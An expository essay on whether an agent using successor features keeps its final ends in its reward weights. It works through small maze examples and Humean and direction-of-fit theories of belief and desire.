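# Successor features, belief and desire: do an agent's final ends lie in its reward weights?

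## Value, belief and desire: the ideas needed

Successor features are a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the rewards its actions bring. An agent that uses them works out how good an action is from two things it stores, a prediction of what will follow from the action and a list of weights giving the worth of each kind of thing predicted. Philosophers have long explained human action by a similar-looking pair, what people believe and what they want. If the two pairs match, anyone who could inspect the weights could tell what the agent wants as an end in itself. Judging whether they match requires some terms from both fields.

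### Reward and value

Reinforcement learning models an agent's interaction with its environment as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (its position in a maze, say), chooses an action, then enters a new state and receives a number, the reward. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) surveys the family of methods that includes successor features, and starts from the standard formal version of this picture, the Markov decision process. A Markov decision process assumes that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the agent's earlier path. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability that it takes each available action in each state.

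The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over the long run, though later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every further step of delay, so that the total to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of an action is the expected size of this sum if the agent takes the action now and follows its policy from then on.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. Two empty stretches of passage on the left lead to a tank of water worth 10. A berry bush worth 7 is one step away on the right, with nothing beyond it. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the left turn has a value of 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, which beats 7. At γ = 0.8 its value is only 6.4, so the agent does better to go right, although the maze and the worth of the water haven't changed. The value also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent turns back halfway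 on every second trip and finds nothing when it does, the left turn is worth about 4, even at γ = 0.9. A figure like 8.1 therefore combines the layout of the maze, the worth of water to the agent, the agent's patience, and what the agent will do later.

In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas describes reward as the intrinsic desirability of a state and value as the discounted reward the agent can expect to follow from it. In Haas's example, grinding coffee beans is almost certainly not rewarding, but it has a high value because it leads to drinking the coffee, which may be rewarding. Haas also reports a bolder claim, the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by an agent's goals and purposes comes down to maximising expected total reward. Anyone who accepts this hypothesis has already decided to look for an agent's ends in its rewards.

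A designer decides which states bring an artificial agent reward, but an animal has to assign value to its sensations, such as the taste of an apple, by itself. Juechems and Summerfield, whom Haas cites, call the puzzle of how it does this the paradox of reward. Haas assumes that minds assign such values unconsciously and leaves open how they do it.

An agent seldom knows the values of its actions or states at the outset. It could learn them by finishing each trip, adding up what it received and correcting its estimates afterwards. In temporal-difference learning it corrects each estimate sooner, moving it towards the estimate it makes one step later. Haas compares this to weather forecasting: if Monday's forecast gives a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday and Tuesday's gives 60 per cent, the forecaster can lower Monday's figure on Tuesday, without waiting for Saturday. For the value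 V of a state s, the rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached, r is the reward it got on the way, and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the old estimate and the better-informed one.

In the same maze, with γ at 0.9, η at 0.5 and every estimate starting at zero, the agent walks left three times. On the first trip, only the estimate for the stretch next to the tank rises, to 5. On the second, the estimate for the stretch before it rises to 2.25, which is half of 0.9 × 5. On the third, the estimate for the fork rises to about 1. Value spreads backwards from the water by one step per trip, and places that offer the agent nothing in themselves eventually have high values, with 10 for the stretch next to the tank, 9 for the stretch before it and 8.1 for the fork.

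This rule is one reason philosophers and neuroscientists take reinforcement learning seriously as an account of minds as well as machines. Haas reports that researchers in the 1990s found that the rule closely describes the firing of dopamine neurons, which respond when things turn out better or worse than expected.

### Storing values and computing them

An agent that learns in this way and stores only the resulting values is model-free. At the fork, it looks up one value for left and one for right and takes the turn with the higher value. A model-based agent instead stores a one-step model, which records where each action leads from each state and what reward each state brings. It calculates the value of turning left only when it needs it, by chaining these steps together.

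The two agents behave alike until something changes. Suppose someone drains the tank and then sets each agent down beside it, so that the agent learns the tank is dry without walking the passage. The model-based agent changes one entry from 10 to 0. Back at the fork, it computes a value of 0 for the left turn and goes right. The model-free agent still stores a value of 8.1 for the left turn. With the learning rate used above, it walks to the dry tank four times before that value drops below 7. A blocked passage would cause the same kind of problem. As Carvalho and colleagues explain, a local change in the world usually requires only a local change in a model, but it makes stored values wrong all along the route.

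The model-free agent gains speed in return. One standard way of computing values from a model is to go through every state and recompute its value from those of the states it can lead to. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the number of operations in each pass is roughly the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With four actions and a thousand states, that is about four million operations per pass, and the agent needs several passes. Simulating possible futures one by one can take even longer, since the number of simulations grows exponentially with their length.

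Animals seem to use both model-free and model-based learning. Haas links the first to habit and the second to goal-directed choice, and experiments on rats show the difference. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever and made the rats sick after eating the pellets, until the rats refused them. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, these rats pressed it less than untreated rats from the start, before pressing could teach them anything new. A year later Adams found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply after the same treatment, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing.

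The model-based agent records where actions lead separately from what is rewarding. The model-free agent stores only the value 8.1. Carvalho and colleagues place successor features between the two, because an agent that uses them stores long-run predictions already added up, as a model-free agent stores values, but records the worth of what it predicts separately.

### Belief and desire

A man takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and thinks it will rain. If he lacked either the desire or the belief, then other things being equal he would leave the umbrella at home. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes an account that characterises desire by how it combines with belief to produce action, rather than by any particular feeling. Without some such account, it would be hard even to ask whether a machine has desires, since nobody knows how to look for the feeling in a machine.

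On a common account, a creature desires an outcome if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that outcome about. The definition mentions belief to avoid a counterexample to a simpler proposal, with which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins, that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she does not want to. Beliefs represent how things are and what would lead to what, and they ought to change when the world turns out otherwise, whereas a desire moves the agent to change the world. Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit.

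This action-based theory is the most widely held, but it has rivals. Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure, others to seeing a thing as good, and others to attention that keeps returning to the reasons in a thing's favor. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with the mechanism of reward-based learning. On his theory, a creature could desire sunny days without being moved to act or feeling anything when the sun came out, as long as its representations of sunny days drove its learning in the right way. Many people find that hard to accept, as the Encyclopedia entry acknowledges.

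The Humean theory of motivation, named after the philosopher David Hume, holds that action needs both a belief and a desire. In the standard version, which Smith (2013) sets out in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, an agent has a final desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake, and a belief about how moving in some way will bring that thing about. Together these form an instrumental desire, which moves the body. Smith adds that, for the agent to be coherent, the strength of the instrumental desire should be proportional to both the strength of the final desire and the probability that the means will work. If a final desire has strength 10 and the agent gives some means an 80 per cent chance of success, the desire for the means should have strength 8, which is the same calculation used for expected reward in reinforcement learning.

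Sinhababu (2009) defends a stronger version, with two parts, in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*. First, action requires a desire, and needs no mental state beyond a desire and a belief about means. Second, reasoning can change our desires only if a desire is among its premises. Without the second part, Sinhababu argues, reason could produce new desires by itself, which would reverse Hume's view that reason serves the passions. Sinhababu offers both parts as claims about human beings, not about every possible agent.

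Opponents reply that people sometimes act from a sense of duty, or from a judgement that something is good, without a prior desire. Sinhababu answers that desires and beliefs explain the same actions and feelings with fewer kinds of mental process. The dispute is still open, but it is mostly about whether belief and desire explain all of human motivation. Both sides agree that they explain much of it.

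Another objection is harder to answer. If "desire" means only whatever joins with a belief to cause action, the Humean theory is true but barely informative, and if it means something richer, the theory may be false. On Sinhababu's richer account, desires also bring pleasure when their objects come to seem more likely, and they draw attention to whatever the agent associates with those objects. A number in a machine could meet the first definition much more easily than Sinhababu's.

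### Final and instrumental ends

Hume noticed that if we keep asking someone why they want something, they eventually have no further answer. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) quotes his example of a man who exercises to keep his health, and wants his health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man can give no reason. Hume writes, "This is an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object." Freedom from pain is for him a final end, something he wants for its own sake. Exercise is an instrumental end, which he wants because of what he expects it to lead to. If he stopped believing that exercise kept him healthy, he would no longer have this reason to want it.

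One thing can be an end of both kinds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. The entry also describes a relation that is easy to mistake for that of means to end. Someone who wants to be civil may want to refrain from shouting at a noisy drunk, where refraining is part of being civil rather than a means to it. The entry calls this desire to refrain a realizer desire.

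De Font-Reaulx turns the distinction between final and instrumental ends into a formula. The value V of an outcome o is its intrinsic worth r(o) plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −100 to her and staying free of it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. Her expected loss falls from 20 to 5, so being vaccinated has a value of 15 for her, even if it has no intrinsic worth. If she learned she was already immune, its value would drop to zero, though she would dislike flu as much as before. An observer who saw only that she chose the vaccine might conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. De Font-Reaulx warns against this confusion of reward with value because it gets Miriam's psychology wrong and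 hides the aim that explains her choice.

Schroeder's theory, which identifies desire with reward, covers only what a creature wants for its own sake. Haas proposes instead that to desire something is to assign it either reward or expected value, again below the level of conscious thought. Wanting the coffee and wanting to grind the beans then both count as desires. On this proposal, final ends are the things assigned reward, and instrumental ends are the things assigned value because they lead to reward.

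The left turn at the fork had a value of 8.1. An agent with successor features can store this value as the product of two numbers. One is 0.81, how much water it expects to reach, discounted for delay, and the other is 10, what reaching water is worth. The 0.81 looks like something the agent believes, and the 10 like something it wants. Does splitting a value estimate into a prediction and a set of weights separate the agent's beliefs from its desires, and are the weights its final ends?

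## How successor features divide value into predictions and weights

The idea of splitting value into predictions and rewards predates successor features. In 1993 the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan showed that an agent can compute values from a table of how often it expects to visit each state and a list of each state's reward. Successor features generalise Dayan's method by replacing the states with features, such as "water reached", that many states can share.

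### The successor representation

The sum that defines value takes rewards in the order in which the agent receives them. Dayan's version sorts them by state instead. Suppose a state brings a reward of 3 whenever the agent enters it, and the agent will enter it on its first step and again on its third. With γ at 0.9, the two rewards add 3 + 0.81 × 3 = 5.43 to the value. The agent gets the same figure by first adding up the discounted visits, 1 + 0.81 = 1.81, and then multiplying by 3. Doing this for every state gives

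V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

The sum runs over all states s′, and R(s′) is the reward for entering s′. M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows its policy π. In matrix form, V = MR. Dayan called M the successor representation. Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that mathematicians already had essentially the same object, the fundamental matrix of a Markov chain.

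An agent with a one-step model can calculate M. Let T(i, j) be the chance that an agent in state i, choosing by its policy, enters state j next. Multiplying the matrix T by itself gives the chances for two steps ahead, T³ gives them for three steps, and so on. Carvalho and colleagues discount these matrices and add them up:

M = T + γT² + γ²T³ + … = T(I − γT)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The closed form on the right is the matrix version of the rule that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) for a number x between 0 and 1.

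M always describes the future under one particular policy, as a small maze shows. From the start, a left turn leads along a passage to water, and a right turn leads along another passage to food. Each is two steps away, and the trip ends at either one. If the agent always turns left and γ is 0.9, the row of M for the start has a 1 for the left passage, 0.9 for the water and 0 for everything else. If the agent tosses a coin to choose, the passages get 0.5 each and the water and food get 0.45 each.

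The entries can exceed 1, so they aren't probabilities. In an example grid from Carvalho and colleagues, an agent wandering at random has an entry of 5.97 for a nearby square because it keeps coming back there. M also contains less information than T. An entry of 0.9 for water could mean that the agent is certain to arrive on the second step or that it has a 90 per cent chance of arriving on the first.

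Some authors also count the agent's present state as a visit. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) defines M as I + γT + γ²T² + …, which would make the entry for water 0.81. Counting the present state multiplies every prediction about later states by one more γ and doesn't affect which turn is better.

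### From states to features

With a thousand states, M has a million entries, and an agent that sees the world through a camera may never be in exactly the same state twice. An agent using M must also learn a separate reward for each of two identical water tanks. Gershman and colleagues credit White with extending the method from states to features in 1995. The name "successor features" comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the expected reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a is a weighted sum of the features of that transition:

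r(s, a, s′) = φ(s, a, s′) · w

Here φ is a list of numbers describing the transition, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. If the features are "water reached" and "food reached", a step that ends at the water has φ = (1, 0). With w = (1, 0.2), its reward is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.

Write Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, so that

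Q(s, a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. Substituting φ·w for each reward gives

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …]

Every term now contains w, which is the same at each step and doesn't depend on what happens, so it can come outside the brackets:

Q(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …] · w

What remains in the brackets is the expected discounted sum of future features. This is the predictive map ψ, also known as the successor features, and so

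Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The derivation assumes that w stays constant over the whole period being predicted. An animal whose thirst fades as it drinks violates this assumption, because its second drink is worth less than its first, but the formula gives both the same weight. Carvalho and colleagues describe the Option Keyboard, which chooses new weights in each state, but the agent still scores its actions as if the latest weights would last. The formula also applies one discount factor to every feature, and this factor is part of ψ, so a less patient agent has smaller numbers in ψ even if it expects the same events.

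Dayan's representation is the case with one feature per state, equal to 1 when the agent enters that state and 0 otherwise. The weights are then the rewards R, and ψ is a row of M. Barreto and colleagues also consider one feature for every combination of state, action and next state. A thousand states and four actions would then require four million features. A feature that never brings reward adds nothing to the value, so an agent needs no more features than there are rewarded transitions, and two are enough for the maze with water and food.

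Barreto and colleagues note that assuming reward is a weighted sum of features excludes no reward function, because one of the features could be the reward itself. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) makes the same point. If the reward is the only feature, however, w is the number 1 and ψ is the ordinary value function. The formula still holds but separates nothing, so how much the split can reveal depends on the choice of features.

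### Water and food

In the small maze, the first step of either route brings neither water nor food, and the second step brings one of them. With γ at 0.9, the predictive map at the start is

ψ(left) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (1, 0) = (0.9, 0)

ψ(right) = (0, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.9)

A thirsty agent might have the weights w = (1, 0.2). It values the left turn at 0.9 × 1 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.9 and the right turn at 0 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, so it goes left to the water. Later, when the agent has drunk enough and is hungry, its weights are (0.1, 1). The left turn is now worth 0.09 and the right turn 0.9, so it goes to the food. The agent has learned nothing new about the maze, and the four numbers in its map have not changed. Since this maze offers no further choice after the first turn, those numbers would be the same whatever the agent wanted. In a maze with more forks, the map would also depend on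 which way the agent's policy takes it at each fork.

Barreto and colleagues use thirst and hunger to illustrate what a change in w could represent, and describe the weights as the agent's taste at a given moment. They also give the example of a producer whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change. They allow a weight to reflect how available a feature is as well as how desirable. If the tank in the maze were empty half the time, an agent could keep predicting arrival at the tank and halve the weight it puts on arriving. The weight would then reflect both how often the tank has water and how much the agent wants water.

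### Learning the map

An agent rarely starts out with the right map. It can learn one because the predictions at successive steps have to agree. The features expected from now on are those of the next transition plus the discounted features expected after it:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ + γψ(s′, a′)]

Here a′ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. An equation of this kind, which ties a long-run quantity at one step to the same quantity at the next, is called a Bellman equation. It has the same form as the equation for value, with features in the place of reward, and it leads to the same kind of learning rule:

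ψ(s, a) ← ψ(s, a) + η[φ + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)]

The term in brackets is a list of prediction errors, one for each feature. With a learning rate η of 0.5 and every prediction starting at zero, an agent that walks left three times raises its prediction of water from the left passage to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Its prediction of water from the starting point begins to rise one trip later. It is 0 after the first trip, 0.225 after the second and 0.45 after the third, and it approaches 0.9 with further trips.

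The rule contains no reward term, so an agent could learn this map while neither hungry nor thirsty, as long as it noticed the water and the food. Reward can still affect the map indirectly, because it shapes the policy that chooses a′.

When the map is a neural network, programmers train it to minimise the difference between the two sides of the same equation. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) minimises the squared difference between ψ(s, a) and φ + γψ(s′, a′) over stored transitions. The second ψ comes from a separate copy of the network that this training step doesn't adjust, so the target doesn't change with every correction.

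People may instead learn such maps using an eligibility trace, a fading memory of recently visited states that lets an agent correct its predictions for all of them at once. With a full trace, a single walk to the water would raise the prediction from the start to 0.45, even if the passage had not been learned first. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, looked for signs of traces in the reaction times of 535 people. Each participant identified 1,500 images by pressing keys. The order of the images followed a random walk through a network, so some images tended to come soon after others.

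The models that fitted best combined long-run prediction with a simpler tendency to expect whatever had appeared recently. The estimates for the three types of network ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 means learning only by chaining single steps and 1 means relying fully on traces. People also responded about 30 milliseconds faster in sequences where a trace would already have strengthened their expectation. Recency alone explained more of the variation than long-run prediction alone, so the evidence for a learned map is the variation that long-run prediction explains beyond recency. Under suitable conditions, chaining single steps and using traces eventually produce the same map.

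### Learning the weights

To learn w, an agent needs to compare only the reward it has just received with the reward its weights predicted. Barreto and colleagues treat this as regression, the statistical method of finding the weights that make the average of (r − φ·w)² as small as possible. Their agent corrects its weights after each step:

w ← w + α[r − φ·w]φ

Here α is another learning rate. Suppose both weights start at zero, α is 0.5, and each drink brings a reward of 1. The first drink raises the weight on water to 0.5, and the second raises it to 0.75. The weight on food stays at zero because the food feature is zero when the agent drinks. The rule doesn't use later steps, so the agent could learn the worth of water from a bowl in front of it, without knowing any route to water. A designer can also give the agent its weights directly.

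An agent with a stock of past observations can find the weights in a single calculation, which *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as

w = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φr]

The average of φφᵀ measures how often features occur together, and the average of φr measures how much reward accompanies each feature. In the maze, water and food never arrive on the same step, so the formula gives the average reward for each. It cannot determine the weights if they always arrive together. If every meal brought both and was worth 1.2 in total, the weights (1, 0.2) would fit the rewards perfectly, but so would any other pair that adds up to 1.2, such as (0.2, 1).

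*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) states that the regression is exact when some weighted sum of the features equals the reward everywhere. Otherwise the agent gets only the best approximation its features allow. If the tank stands in the shade and the agent finds shade rewarding but has no feature for it, the regression adds the reward for shade to the weight on water.

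Russek and colleagues describe another way to learn the weights, which uses the error in the whole value estimate rather than the error in the immediate reward. This method learns weights that give good value estimates when combined with the agent's current map. The weights match the true one-step rewards if the map is accurate, but can otherwise compensate for its errors. This helps an agent that has to act before it has finished learning its map, but it makes the weights harder to interpret.

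### Swapping the routes

Now suppose someone rebuilds the maze so that the left passage leads to the food and the right passage to the water. The agent is still hungry, with weights of (0.1, 1). Someone places it in each passage until it learns where that passage now leads, then returns it to the start. The correct map at the start is now ψ(left) = (0, 0.9) and ψ(right) = (0.9, 0), which makes the left turn worth 0.9. But the agent hasn't walked from the start since the rebuilding, so its map there hasn't changed. It still values the right turn at 0.9 and the left turn at 0.09, so it goes right and finds water.

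Each drink still brings a reward of 0.1, so the weights are still correct. Only the predictions are wrong, and the agent has to correct them by walking. With a learning rate of 0.5, one trip each way changes both predictions at the start to (0.45, 0.45), and the two turns tie at 0.495. After a second trip each way, the left turn leads by about 0.70 to 0.29. The agent also has to try the left turn when it doesn't look best. If it always took the turn with the higher value, it would keep going right, since the value of going right would fall towards 0.09 but never below it.

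Wrong weights could compensate for a wrong map. Multiplying the old map by the weights (1, 0.1) gives 0.9 for the left turn and 0.09 for the right, which are the correct values. If the old map stayed fixed, an agent that learned its weights from errors in value, as Russek and colleagues describe, could end up with these weights. It would choose correctly, but anyone who read its weights would mistake a hungry agent for a thirsty one. Learning the weights by regression on immediate rewards avoids this because it doesn't use the map.

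### What each agent stores and computes

The same maze shows how a successor-feature agent compares with the model-free and model-based agents described earlier. All three start with the thirsty agent's weights or rewards.

| | Model-free | Successor features | Model-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored for the choice at the start | The values 0.9 and 0.18 | The predictions (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9), and the weights (1, 0.2) | Where each turn and passage leads, and the worth of water and food |
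| Computed at the start | Nothing beyond picking the higher value | ψ·w for each turn | The outcome of each route, step by step |
| After water and food change in worth | Relearns the values by walking | Changes the weights | Changes the two rewards |
| After the routes swap | Relearns the values by walking | Relearns the map by walking | Changes where the two passages lead |

In a maze with a thousand states, four actions and two features, the model-free agent stores 4,000 values. The agent with successor features stores 8,000 predictions and two weights, and it needs only eight multiplications to score its four actions. The model-based agent may need millions of operations. The agent with successor features can therefore choose with almost as little computation as the model-free agent, and it adjusts to a change in rewards almost as easily as the model-based agent. Its main weakness is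 that it adapts poorly when actions start to lead to different states.

Russek and colleagues showed both the strength and the weakness in simulations based on the psychologist Edward Tolman's rat mazes. In one simulation, an agent using the successor representation wandered through a maze without rewards. They then repeatedly placed it at a spot where it received a reward. When it next began at the start of the maze, it immediately took the shortest path to that spot. An agent that stored values and could look one step ahead failed, because it had learned nothing about the paths leading to the reward.

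In another simulation, the experimenters blocked the shortest path to a reward and let the agent discover the barrier only from the square next to it. The agent corrected its predictions for that square but not for the squares leading to it, so when it was back at the start, it headed for the barrier. No setting of its parameters prevented this. Russek and colleagues also designed an agent that stores a one-step model and recalculates M from it before each choice. This agent can use what it learns about a single step to correct its predictions everywhere, but it needs more computation at each choice than an agent that stores M itself.

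## The argument that the map is belief and the weights are desire

The case for finding an agent's final ends in its reward weights has four premises.

1. The agent's estimate of an action's value is exactly ψ·w.
2. The agent corrects ψ only when ψ mispredicts what happens, as a person corrects a belief.
3. The weights w settle which predicted outcomes attract the agent, and they can change without any error in ψ, as a desire can.
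4. Whatever the agent values for its consequences gets that value through ψ, so only w assigns value that isn't derived from something else.

Therefore the agent's final ends lie in w.

Premise 1 is true by design. An agent with a poor map, or with no feature for something it finds rewarding, will misjudge how good an action is, but its estimate is still the product of ψ and w. The product doesn't show which factor is the belief, so the argument needs premises 2 and 3 to establish that. For example, a value of 0.9 falls to 0.45 whether the agent expects half as much water or values water half as much.

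Premise 4 rests on the Bellman equation for ψ. Multiplying both sides by w gives

Q(s, a) = E[φ·w + γψ(s′, a′)·w]

The first term is the worth of what happens on this step, and the second is the worth of what it leads to. De Font-Reaulx similarly divided the value of an outcome into its intrinsic worth and its impact on other outcomes. In the small maze, where the weights are (1, 0.2), the thirsty agent's left turn brings neither water nor food on the first step, so the first term is 0 and the turn's whole value of 0.9 comes from the second term. When the agent arrives at the water, the first term is 1 and the second is 0, because the trip ends there.

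The map alone doesn't determine which action is better, because if both weights were 0, every action would have a value of 0, whatever the agent expected to follow from it. This fits the Humean theory of motivation, which, as Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, denies that belief, knowledge or any other cognitive state has motivating force.

### Direction of fit

The idea behind premises 2 and 3 comes from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record, and desires are like the list.

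In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tries to replace the metaphor with a claim about causes. Roughly, a belief that p "tends to go out of existence" when the person has a perception with the content that p is false. A desire that p tends to survive the same perception, and disposes the person to make p true. Smith uses this distinction to defend the Humean theory of motivation.

The maze agent passes this test. Suppose it has learned that the left passage leads straight to water, so its prediction of water there is 1. The weight on water is also 1, and both learning rates are 0.5. The agent walks down the passage and finds that someone has removed the tank, so the water feature φ and the reward are both 0 on that step. The prediction falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) = 0.5. The weight stays at 1, because its learning rule multiplies every correction by φ. The agent now expects less water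 in that passage but is as strongly drawn to water as before.

Now suppose the tank is there but the water has turned salty, and drinking it brings no reward. The agent reached water, as predicted, so its map doesn't change. The weight falls to 1 + 0.5 × (0 − 1) × 1 = 0.5. So w has changed without any error in ψ, as premise 3 requires.

The weight has changed because of a different error, though. The agent expected a reward of 1 for drinking and received 0, so it corrected the weight much as it would correct a prediction. A weight learned in this way behaves like a desire to reach water, since it survives the discovery that there is none, but it also behaves like a belief about how rewarding water is. Premise 3 is easier to defend when a designer sets the weights, or when hunger changes them directly, because prediction errors then need not affect them.

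### The critics of direction of fit

Smith's definition depends on a perception that can end a belief, but Sobel and Copp (2001) argue in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* that no suitable perception exists. An experienced driver on a hot day sees what look like puddles ahead but still believes the road is dry, because the driver doesn't trust the appearance of water. Smith could require the person to accept the perception as accurate, or to count it as evidence, but accepting something as accurate is already believing it, so the definition would explain belief by means of belief. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) likewise says that the state meant to end the belief looks and functions like a belief itself.

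The learning rule for ψ avoids the circle only because the designer has decided in advance what counts as evidence and the agent is too simple to doubt what it senses. The rule uses only numbers, and one of them, φ, is a reading of what has just happened. But the agent corrects its prediction towards φ + γψ(s′, a′), and the second part of that target is another stored prediction. If the entries in ψ are beliefs, the agent mostly corrects beliefs by comparing them with other beliefs. It could avoid this by waiting until the end of each trip and adding up the features it had met, but it would still have no way to reject a false reading. If its water sensor failed, it would revise its map as though the tank had gone.

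Sobel and Copp also give counterexamples to Smith's test. Fred sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain, but remains sure that it won't rain. Jim will not let any appearance shake his conviction that 2 + 2 = 4. These are surely beliefs, though they don't give way when they should under the test. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, until they start losing. Until then she really does want them to win, but her desire disappears when she sees that they won't.

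A predictive map can be as resistant to change as Fred. After the routes in the small maze changed places, the agent's predictions for the starting point stayed wrong until it had walked from there. A designer can also freeze a map after training, so that no observation changes it. Freezing doesn't seem to turn the map into a desire, since the agent still uses it to work out where each turn leads. A designer could also give the agent weights like Sue's, by lowering the weight on water whenever a search for water fails, but the current weights would still determine what the agent went after.

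Some philosophers explain direction of fit by what ought to happen. Beliefs ought to change to fit the world, and the world ought to change to fit desires, whether or not either does. On this view, a frozen map could still be a belief, because it ought to change when it is wrong. Sobel and Copp reply that this reverses the order of explanation. A state is subject to the standards for belief because it is a belief, so those standards can't be what makes it one. Likewise, the map's errors matter because the agent relies on it to predict, which is a fact about how the agent works.

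Other critics argue that no single notion of direction of fit meets every requirement of Smith's defence of the Humean theory. A notion that separates beliefs from desires, for example, may not show that every action requires a desire. Direction of fit may also conflate how a state represents things with what would make someone revise it. Assuming and fantasising arguably represent things as belief does, but nobody gives up a fantasy because the world doesn't match it. Premise 2 concerns only revision, so it would not establish that ψ represents the world as a belief does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little sign that philosophers will soon agree on what direction of fit is.

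These objections aren't specific to successor features. If direction of fit can't separate belief from desire, it can't separate a man's belief that it will rain from his wish to stay dry, any more than it can separate ψ from w. The critics remove one argument for calling the weights desires, but they leave open whether the weights are less like desires than his wish is.

### Causal roles instead

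Sobel and Copp reject direction of fit without rejecting functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does. They suggest that beliefs and desires differ in many ways, including the inferences they take part in. Premises 2 and 3 could then be restated without the metaphor. The map records what the agent's actions lead to, changes in response to errors in that record, and favours no action by itself. The weights favour some outcomes over others. They affect the agent's choice between actions only through the map, but changing the weights alone can reverse that choice.

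All of this is true of the maze agent, and a programmer could confirm it by changing one factor at a time. The agent also fits the action-based theory of desire, which is Smith's own view, as Holton (2009) explains in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*. An agent with the weights (1, 0.2) goes left while its map predicts water on the left, and goes right once it learns that the water is on the right.

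However, the restated premises are weaker than the originals. A predictive map plays a much smaller part in reasoning than a person's beliefs do. Someone who hears that a bridge has closed can infer at once that every route across it is closed. The agent that Russek and colleagues simulated found a barrier across its path, but once back at the start, it set off towards the barrier again.

The weights may also count as desires only because desire has been defined too broadly, as whatever combines with belief to cause action. Holton points out that intentions also move people to act, though they plausibly differ from desires, for instance in being more under our control. A causal-role version of the argument therefore supports the claim that ψ and w play the roles of belief and desire in choosing. Whether w has enough of desire's other features to be a desire depends on which theory of desire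 is right.

### Why the design matters

The argument has much less support in an agent that stores finished action values. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes Q-learning, the standard method of this kind. Suppose such an agent gives the step from the left passage to the water a value of 1. If the tank has gone or the water is salty, the agent receives no reward and lowers the value to 0.5. You can't tell from the stored number whether the agent has lost an expectation or a liking.

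The difference matters when there is a second tank elsewhere. If an agent with successor features finds the first tank missing, it still values the route to the second as before. If it finds the water salty, it immediately halves the value of every route to water, assuming it has a single feature for all water. In either case, the Q-learner doesn't change its value for the second route until it tries that route. Premises 2 and 3 can't be stated for the Q-learner, because it has no separate parts for them to describe.

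A model-based agent also keeps the parts separate, and in one respect more cleanly. Butlin's example is R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of expected transitions and another of expected rewards. The transition table depends only on how the world responds to each action, whereas an entry in ψ also depends on what the agent will do later under the policy it has learned. If R-Max has final ends, the reward table is the obvious place to look for them, for much the same reasons as w.

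So the argument isn't specific to successor features. Successor features extend it to agents that don't plan, which may affect what kind of agents they are. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learners can meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which search forward through a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. An agent that only multiplies ψ by w doesn't search forward through a model.

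### Where desires lie in a reinforcement learner

On Haas's view, to assign expected value to something is to desire it, so the thirsty agent desires to turn left even though the turn itself brings no reward. That desire can't lie in w alone, because it depends equally on what the map predicts. Haas's view therefore allows that the agent's final ends lie in the weights, but not that all its desires do.

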